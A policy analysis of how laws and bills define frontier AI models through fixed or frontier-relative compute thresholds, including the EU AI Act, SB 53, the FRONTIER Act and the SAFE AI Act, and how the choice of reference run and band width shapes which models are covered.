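# Legal definitions tied to the AI frontier, and how leading developers can manipulate them

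## What a frontier-relative rule is and why one might be wanted

A frontier-relative rule covers AI models that come close enough to the most advanced models existing at the time, a group known in the field as the frontier. Most laws aimed at the most advanced models instead use a fixed threshold, covering any model whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. One simple frontier-relative rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. That largest run is the reference run, and the band is the distance below it within which a model is still covered. Leading companies release new models every few months, and under this rule the threshold rises without new legislation whenever someone completes a larger run.

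### Counting computation

To train a model, a developer exposes it to a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers (parameters) that make it up. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares it to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is a total and is easily confused with chip speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second.

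Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws, would therefore take some 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for ten weeks. Real chips run below full speed, so the true number would be higher.

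Suppose the reference run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the band is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule covers a model trained with 8 × 10^25. If a competitor later finishes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the model is no longer covered, although it has not changed.

### Why lawmakers filter by compute

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk, but the two are connected only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

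The main argument for compute thresholds is that the alternatives are poor. Developers can't test what a model can do until much of its training is over. Testing also takes scarce expertise, and developers can deliberately make a model score low. Compute, by contrast, is a single number that developers calculate before training because large runs are expensive. A regulator can therefore impose duties, such as protecting the model against theft, before a run begins. The data centre that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer can cut compute to stay under a threshold, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

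Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, at 2024 prices. A high compute threshold therefore spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

All this makes compute suitable as a first filter. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and examine the model for dangers. The results mostly determine which safeguards the law then requires. They compare this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large online platforms, which must then assess their risks.

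Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that even the first filter will last. He argues that laws of this type assume capability comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Newer "reasoning" models gain ability in other ways, such as by working longer on each question. If so, the largest training run may not produce the most capable model, and a rule that uses the size of the run to identify that model could miss it.

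### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold ages in two opposite ways at once.

First, training compute is growing. Budgets are rising, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and projects that around 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. In this projection, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every eighteen months. A fixed threshold set above every existing model would therefore cover many models within a few years, most of them well behind the leaders.

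The other comes from better algorithms, as researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at roughly sixfold a year. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in about fifteen months. If the legal threshold is still 10^26, it will no longer cover a new model with the capabilities that worried the law's drafters.

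In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, he warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

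McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. Growth projections like Epoch AI's therefore call for some caution too, since they depend on outside estimates wherever companies publish nothing.

A frontier-relative rule copes well with growth in training compute. If the threshold rises with the largest training run, the number of models near the frontier should stay manageable, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect it to hold roughly steady from year to year. But the rule makes the problem of improving algorithms worse, because a rising threshold exempts more capable models than a fixed one. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP today and the two growth rates above continue. Next year, the most capable model below a fixed threshold will match one that would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the threshold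 follows the largest run, it will have risen to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the most capable model below it will match one that would need about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Both growth rates are rough, but the direction of the effect does not depend on their exact values.

A frontier-relative rule does not hold the permitted level of danger constant, so the case for it must rest on something else. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist's summary of expert workshops held in 2023, describes two meanings of "frontier AI". The term can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or it can mean any model above a certain level of riskiness, which over time will include models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist judged the first to be the more feasible target for regulation, because nobody can say with confidence what the next and largest models will do, and governments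 first need to see what is coming. They also noted that such a frontier can be "thin", covering only models of unprecedented scale or ability, or "thicker", with some room behind the leaders. A rule can set this thickness by using a band.

One objection to a frontier-relative rule is that a model that could help someone build a weapon last year can still do so this year, even if larger models now exist. Heim and Koessler partly answer this by arguing that regulators learn which models are in fact harmless, and that society may get better at coping with the others. Sometimes that will be true. Software companies can patch the flaws that a model has learned to exploit, but defences against a new pathogen may take far longer to build. The choice between a relative threshold and an absolute one therefore depends largely on the kind of danger. A relative threshold suits cases where the danger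 is not knowing what a new model can do, because it moves with the frontier. If the danger is a known ability, the compute threshold should fall over time as developers need less compute to produce that ability.

### Four ways to write the rule

A drafter who wants the line to move has four main forms to choose from. The wording below is illustrative.

| Form | Example | What someone must find out to apply it |
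|---|---|---|
| Formula | "Any model trained with at least one tenth of the training compute of the largest run to date" | The compute of the largest run, and of the model in question |
| Verbal comparison | "Any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models" | Which models are the most advanced, and by what test |
| Ranking | "The five developers with the most capable models" | An order of merit among developers |
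| Revisable number | "Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or such other figure as the minister may set" | The model's own compute, and the figure now in force |

The formula is the most mechanical. Anyone with the two numbers can apply it, and a developer planning a run can work out beforehand whether the run will fall inside the band, provided the reference run does not change in the meantime.

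A verbal comparison is harder to apply but stays current longer. Caputo quotes a definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, and it makes no assumption about compute. But a developer cannot know before training whether a model will meet it, and two honest experts using different tests may disagree afterwards about whether it does.

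Rankings come closest to how people talk about the frontier. Sexton's memo lists seven models from seven companies as the frontier of May 2026. Caputo suspects that European regulators, regardless of their statute's wording, have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch. A ranking fixes the number of regulated firms, but it doesn't account for the gaps between them. The developer in fifth place comes under the rule whether it trails the leader by a little or by a factor of a hundred.

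A revisable number is a fixed threshold that an official can update. The European Union's AI Act, at 10^25 training operations, and the American executive order of 2023, at 10^26 and since revoked, both took this form. It gives developers the most certainty on any given day, but it is frontier-relative only to the extent that the official updates it in time.

### Where the idea came from

The early literature on frontier regulation came close to the formula without stating it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an influential proposal for overseeing the most capable models, discusses in Appendix A how a statute might define which models it covers. It starts with a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Because better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute, it suggests that the threshold could fall automatically as new models improve on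 standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

Anderljung and colleagues also describe a relative definition, though it uses a different comparison from the one later writers adopted. Regulation would apply only to models expected to exceed the most capable models already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, so its scope would narrow as evidence of safety accumulated. They acknowledge that a new model may use less compute and less data than a known safe one and still surpass it through a better algorithm, so being smaller does not make it safe. They found none of their options fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation.

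A year later, Heim and Koessler sorted models into those above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) and below it (10^24 to 10^25). A threshold that covers only the top group focuses on models with unprecedented and unpredictable abilities but may miss some dangerous ones. Including the middle group lets governments check what the leading companies report about their current models. Including the lowest group as well adds a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models will prove harmless. These figures describe the frontier as of mid-2024, when no developer had officially reported a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

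The same paper suggests that a threshold could take a "dynamic value", tied either to the highest-compute model at any given time or to a point one order of magnitude below it. Regulators, it adds, should keep the power to override that value. The paper mentions this approach as one option and does not explain in detail how it would work.

To apply such a rule, a regulator needs to know how much compute the largest training run used, but developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Even McCandlish's disclosure covered only "most" of a year's models and did not reveal the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, could say only that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The central difficulty with every frontier-relative rule is that the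 regulated firms produce the figures that set the threshold. A company's status under a fixed threshold depends on its own figures, whereas under a relative one every company's status depends on the leader's figures and on the leader's earlier choice of how large a run to attempt. With a band of one order of magnitude, a leader that trains at 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^26 raises the threshold from 9 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers any model in between.

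## How current laws and bills define the frontier

Most American laws and bills on "frontier" AI do not compare models with the frontier. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as did the main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced. The European Union's AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones but attaches a fixed figure to the comparison. An American export rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework, compared closed models with the best model that anyone could download, but the government later abandoned the rule. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three members of Congress released in December 2026, would measure from the frontier to limit how fast companies may advance it.

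| Instrument | Where the line is | Does it move by itself? | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, with the leading models | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | No | The same models |
| AI Diffusion Framework (abandoned in May 2025) | 10^26 operations, or the strongest openly published model if that is stronger | Yes, with open models | Exports of unpublished model weights |
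| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No | Developers of such models, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 operations | No | Developers of such models |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | 10^26 operations | No | Developers of such models, in three tiers by revenue and spending |
| SAFE AI Act, growth limits | A maximum rate of growth in capabilities or inputs | Yes, from the current level | Companies developing frontier models |

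### The European Union's moving definition and fixed presumption

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or border control. After ChatGPT arrived, the EU scrambled to modify the Act to deal with generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The chapter it added puts basic duties on providers of general-purpose models, which are roughly those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

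A model enters the heavier class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general ...". The definition contains no number or date, and the threshold rises whenever a better model appears.

The plural "models" means the comparison is with a leading group, but the Act does not specify how large the group is, or whether a model must match the leaders in every field or only in one, such as biology. "Recorded" suggests capabilities that someone has measured and written down. Article 3(63) narrows the comparison further, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Other models therefore need not match a company's strongest model while the company is only experimenting with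 it in-house. European law thus compares models with the released frontier, which may be some way behind the strongest models that companies have built.

Nobody could apply such a definition quickly to every new model, so Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This threshold stays the same unless the Commission amends it. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, outside estimates put very few models above it, among them OpenAI's GPT-4.

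Since then, the standard in the definition has risen with the most advanced models, while the threshold for the presumption has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. If the reference run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example, the threshold is a fiftieth of that. After one more year of growth at Epoch AI's projected rate, it would be about 1/230 of the reference run. The Act would then presume that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in the world, though its developer would need far better methods than everyone else to achieve that.

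Conversely, a model could advance the frontier using less than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would not apply, but the model would still meet the definition in Article 3(64), and its provider would still have to notify the Commission.

In practice, the burden of proof depends on training compute. Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider that thinks its model has fallen behind the leaders must persuade the Commission. Below that threshold, the provider makes the comparison itself, but the Commission can designate the model if the provider wrongly concludes that it is behind. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission considers, including the model's size, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. Reach can matter as much as ability, because a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which is one of the criteria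 for designation.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. To rebut the compute presumption, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

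It is less clear what would count as a good argument. Read literally, Article 52(2) concerns a model that has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. That is hard to show, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could more easily challenge the presumption itself, by arguing that its model used a lot of compute but is well behind today's leaders, so it lacks high-impact capabilities and cannot carry the risks specific to them. Reading Article 52(2) to allow this argument fits the word "presumed" better. It also gives the moving definition some practical effect, since each advance at the frontier strengthens the case of every provider behind it.

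The word "exceptionally" suggests the opposite, because most models above 10^25 FLOP will be trailing models as the frontier advances, and an exception would not normally cover most cases. A drafter who wants trailing models to leave the class should provide for that directly, which the Act does only in part. If the Commission designated a model, Article 52(5) lets its provider request a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision. The Act has no matching procedure for a model that entered the class through the presumption and has since dropped out of the leading group.

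### The export rule that followed open models

The American government briefly tried another comparison. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it limited exports of AI chips by country. It also introduced a licence requirement for exporting certain model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy and enough chips run the model. There were exceptions for firms based in a group of closely allied countries.

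The export control covered only closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted any such model that was weaker than the strongest model with published weights, since restricting its export would achieve little if foreign buyers could download a better model for free.

The text of such a rule has to settle how to compare the strength of two models. If training compute is the measure, the threshold at any moment is the larger of two numbers:

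threshold = max(10^26, training compute of the largest openly published model)

Suppose the largest open model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold is then 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needs a licence. If someone then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26, the threshold rises to that figure and the closed model no longer needs a licence. Epoch AI estimates that no model, open or closed, had passed 10^26 when the rule appeared, so no open model had yet raised the threshold.

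Unusually, the company that sets this reference point need not be a leader or even subject to American law. A Chinese developer could have raised the threshold for American exporters by publishing the weights of a strong model. The threshold could only rise, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. An open reference model is also easier for a regulator to check than a secret one, because anyone can test what it can do without relying on the developer's word. Its training compute may still be unknown, however.

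The control was never really tested, because on 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Companies had been due to start complying with most of the framework two days later.

### Fixed lines in American state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

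The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of what the computation cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 also uses 10^26 operations.

California and New York use a revenue test only to identify "large frontier developers", according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

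A fixed compute threshold covers a wider range of models as the frontier advances. With a reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the 10^26 threshold covers models trained with as little as a fifth of the leader's compute. A year later, at 4.6-fold annual growth, it covers models trained with as little as one twenty-third of the leader's compute.

The 10^26 threshold can also exclude leading models, as Anthropic's McCandlish warned. A Claude model that advanced the frontier using fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier model under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer there if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. But some duties, such as publishing a report on a model at its release, apply only to models above the threshold. In the EU, the same Claude model would meet the definition on its capabilities alone.

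A 2025 federal bill also relied on a fixed compute threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer could not deploy a covered model, even as open source, without complying with a federal evaluation program. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into force.

### Size tiers in the FRONTIER Act

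The first big federal proposal of 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defined frontier developers partly by revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes in its analysis that the draft, unlike the state laws, required even an ordinary "frontier developer" to have gross revenue above $50 million. A laboratory that trained the world's largest model with investors' money but sold nothing would therefore have fallen outside the definition.

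The bill that followed moved the revenue test to a higher tier. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The text prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 but is plainly a typesetting error. A LessWrong summary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, gives it as 10^26.

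Two further tiers depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months. The developer must pass both tests.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk, a yearly outside audit of compliance with it |
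| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation |

Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Compliance audits check whether a company follows its own framework, and the top tier adds an assessment of whether that framework is good enough.

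These tests pick out large companies, which are not always the ones closest to the frontier. Take three developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations:

- One has spent $12 billion in three years and earned $40 million. It stays in the lowest tier, however good its models are, because it fails the revenue test.
- Another earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion in three years. It is a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.
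- The last earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years. California treats it as large, and the federal bill would not.

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" at the top. That is probably accurate for the heaviest duties but less so for the lowest tier, which covers every developer with a model above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

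Companies can move in and out of the upper tiers. The bill tests their status on the first day of each month, so a firm that cuts its spending will eventually drop to a lower tier. The lowest tier, however, includes any entity that "has trained" a frontier model. A company that did so once in 2026 and never again would still qualify in 2036, unless the official in charge had raised the compute threshold by then.

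The July text's definition of an affiliate needs repair. A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", while statutes usually refer to direct or indirect control. On a literal reading, a subsidiary that the parent owns directly is not an affiliate, so its revenue and spending do not count. A court might well read direct control into the definition, but the drafters should state it, because the provision is meant to stop companies from dividing themselves up.

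The term "foundation model" also limits the bill's scope. To qualify, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A very large model that works only with DNA sequences would probably fail at least one of these conditions. It would then not count as a frontier model, regardless of how much compute it used, even though its output might be just what worries biosecurity experts.

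The July bill's compute line is fixed, but its definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on other companies' models. The definition covers a model that gives "assistance that is not publicly available" to someone developing a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. If a rival has already published an open model that gives the same assistance, a developer could argue that the assistance is now public and its own model adds no risk. The bill blocks part of this argument, because its exception for publicly accessible information applies only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". The phrase about assistance has no such limit. As in the Diffusion Framework, an open release could narrow what the law treats as dangerous, but here it would change the risks that a developer must manage without changing the bill's coverage.

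H.R. 9925 is not law. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained. By December Trahan had put forward a revised version that Obernolte had not joined, though she said the two were still talking.

### The December 2026 bills and the June order

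*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress on 4 December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which was new that week, and the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the release of its draft text to 2 December. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Any proposal not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

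The three bills set different requirements for the models they cover. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing a covered model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal use, so it would cover models still in development, which the EU leaves out. These differences affect how precise a definition has to be. A developer that is unsure whether it must publish a report can publish one anyway, but if it is unsure whether it needs permission, it may have to delay a product or risk breaking the law.

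SAFE's sponsors describe the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That could mean a threshold that moves by formula or one that an official revises, and the two work very differently.

The executive branch already reviews new frontier models before release without any new statute, under an executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. The order makes these reviews voluntary, but they have been less voluntary than it suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

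Outsiders can do little to check where the order draws the line. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose how the framework works. Companies will find it harder to plan around an unpublished line, and so harder to game it. But a developer that officials pass over or single out cannot show that the officials applied the test wrongly.

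### SAFE's limits on growth

SAFE contains a power that the other two bills lack, based on the idea of "pacing the frontier". More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called for such pacing in an open letter in July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction.

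The power would belong to CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on inputs to frontier models, such as compute. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In Hashim's reading, these powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

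A band and a growth limit are both measured from the current frontier. A band determines which developers behind the leader the law covers, while a growth limit determines how far beyond the frontier anyone may go next. For example, if CAISI limited growth in training compute to threefold a year and the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and 4.5 × 10^27 after two. A fixed ceiling would constrain companies more as they approached it, but this one rises each year and so always leaves room for a larger run.

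The quoted wording fits either of two baselines. If growth starts from each company's own level, a leader at 10^27 FLOP may go to 3 × 10^27 next year and a follower at 10^26 only to 3 × 10^26. This slows companies more evenly but protects the leader's position, because the follower can never catch up by using more compute as long as the leader uses its full allowance. If growth starts from the industry's highest level, every company may go to 3 × 10^27. This leaves competition open, but it lets the follower close the gap by increasing its compute thirtyfold in a year.

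Limiting capabilities directly requires a scale on which growth is meaningful, and test scores alone do not provide one. A model that rises from 40% to 80% has doubled its score, but that does not mean it is twice as capable, and a model already at 100% can improve a great deal without its score changing. Inputs such as compute are easier to count, but better algorithms also add capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms bring a sixfold gain each year. At that rate, compute growing 4.6-fold a year is equivalent to about a 28-fold increase in compute at today's efficiency. Holding compute growth to threefold would still leave an 18-fold increase. To slow progress much further, CAISI would have to limit other inputs as well, such as the compute that companies use for experiments or the work that AI systems do in research.

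A growth limit also changes what a company gains from misreporting. Under a band, a developer may want its model to look small enough to fall outside it. Under a growth limit based on its own record, the developer wants its starting level to look high, which raises its ceiling, and its later levels to look low. An inspector would need to check the starting and later levels by the same method.

Hashim and colleagues consider time SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run will grow about tenfold in that time. If the growth limits have the same delay and start from each company's own level, every developer will have 18 months to raise its starting level.

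## Choosing the reference run and the width of the band

None of the laws and bills above draws a compute line at a stated distance below the largest training run. A drafter who wants such a line can write it in one expression:

line = reference run × 10^(−k)

Here k is the width of the band in orders of magnitude. With k = 1 the line is a tenth of the reference run, and with k = 0.5 it is about a third. The drafter has to specify whose run is the reference run, when to record it and how large k should be.

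Suppose five developers have each trained one large model. A used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, B used 3 × 10^26, C used 9 × 10^25, D used 5 × 10^25 and E used 2 × 10^25. If the reference is the largest run and k = 1, the line is 6 × 10^25 and the rule covers A, B and C. Then A trains a new model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The line doubles to 1.2 × 10^26, and the rule no longer covers C, even though C's model hasn't changed.

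A real rule of this kind would have produced a much bigger jump in February 2025. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, with compute estimates for 25 of them. Before that month the largest estimate was 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the line would have been a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised the line ninefold in a day. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, would have too. The figures for those two are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put either model back inside the band.

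### Whose run to measure from

Companies sometimes hold a finished model for months before selling it, so the largest training run may be well ahead of the largest one behind a model on the market. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts in which Anthropic plotted three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The company had released none of them by early December, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

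A might finish its new run in January and release the model in July. C would then drop out in January if the reference is the largest run anyone has trained, or in July if the reference is the largest run behind a released model.

A drafter can answer this question one way for the reference run and another way for coverage. The cautious combination is to measure from released models but cover every trained model, including those still inside the company. The line then rises later, and the rule covers A's new model from the start. The drawback is that the band is wider than the text suggests. While A holds back its new model, a line of 6 × 10^25 is a twentieth of the largest run in existence. A drafter who prefers to measure from all trained models should at least exclude failed runs. Otherwise a huge run that produced nothing usable could raise the line and release other developers from the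 rule.

Choosing between a worldwide and a domestic reference run raises a similar problem. If A is foreign and the other four are domestic, a line based on the largest run in the world is 6 × 10^25, and the rule covers B and C among domestic developers. A line based on the largest domestic run, which is B's, is 3 × 10^25, and the rule also covers D. A worldwide reference reflects the frontier more accurately, but it depends on a figure the regulator may have no power to demand from A. A domestic reference is easier to inspect, but it makes little sense in a country without a leading developer. France's Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If that had been the reference run for a French rule, the line would have been 2.1 × 10^24, less than a two-hundredth of Grok-3's compute.

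One compromise, suggested by the EU's definition, is to count any model on the domestic market, wherever its developer is based. The regulator then has some power over A if A sells there, and otherwise A's run does not affect the line.

A drafter can also measure from the second-largest developer. In the example that is B, so the line is 3 × 10^25 and the rule covers A, B, C and D. A's new run doesn't change the line. The wording needs to specify the second-largest *developer* rather than the second-largest *run*, because after A's new run, the second-largest run is the one for A's own older model, at 6 × 10^26. Measuring from that run would raise the line to 6 × 10^25 and release D.

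A line measured from the second-largest developer still rises when a newcomer takes the lead. If the run of 1.2 × 10^27 had come from an unknown sixth developer, A would have become the second-largest and the line would have doubled, from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25. The old leader's size limits the increase, because its run becomes the new reference. On Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3's arrival would have moved the reference from the models at 3.8 × 10^25 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25, raising the line by a factor of only 1.3.

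The drawback is that the line does not stay a fixed distance from the leader. After A's new run, a line of 3 × 10^25 is a fortieth of the largest run. If the leader pulls far ahead, the rule covers developers that nobody would describe as at the frontier.

### When to record it

If the threshold moved on the day each large run finished, a developer halfway through training could not know whether the rule would cover its model. A snapshot date avoids this by fixing the reference run for a period. In Kumar and Manning's sketch, the regulator notes the largest model at the start of each quarter, and the rule applies to any model trained during that quarter that is at least one-tenth as large.

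Shorter periods between snapshots keep the band closer to its stated width. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will equal about a fifteenth of it after a quarter and a forty-sixth after a year.

Epoch AI's forecast assumes, based on cases such as Grok-3 and GPT-4, that the largest training runs last about 100 days, which is longer than a quarter. "Trained during the quarter" therefore needs a more exact definition. Dating a run by its start is best for the developer, who then knows the line before spending the money, but it favours whoever starts just after a snapshot has raised the line.

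The rule must also specify whether the regulator checks a model once or again at every snapshot. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and later releases do not change that label. A law written the same way would keep C's model covered permanently. If the regulator instead rechecked each quarter, C's model would drop out at the first snapshot after A's new run.

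### How wide to make the band

The table applies three band widths, each measured from the largest run, to the five developers. Its last column gives Kumar and Manning's median forecast of how many new models a year would fall inside each band from 2025 to 2028.

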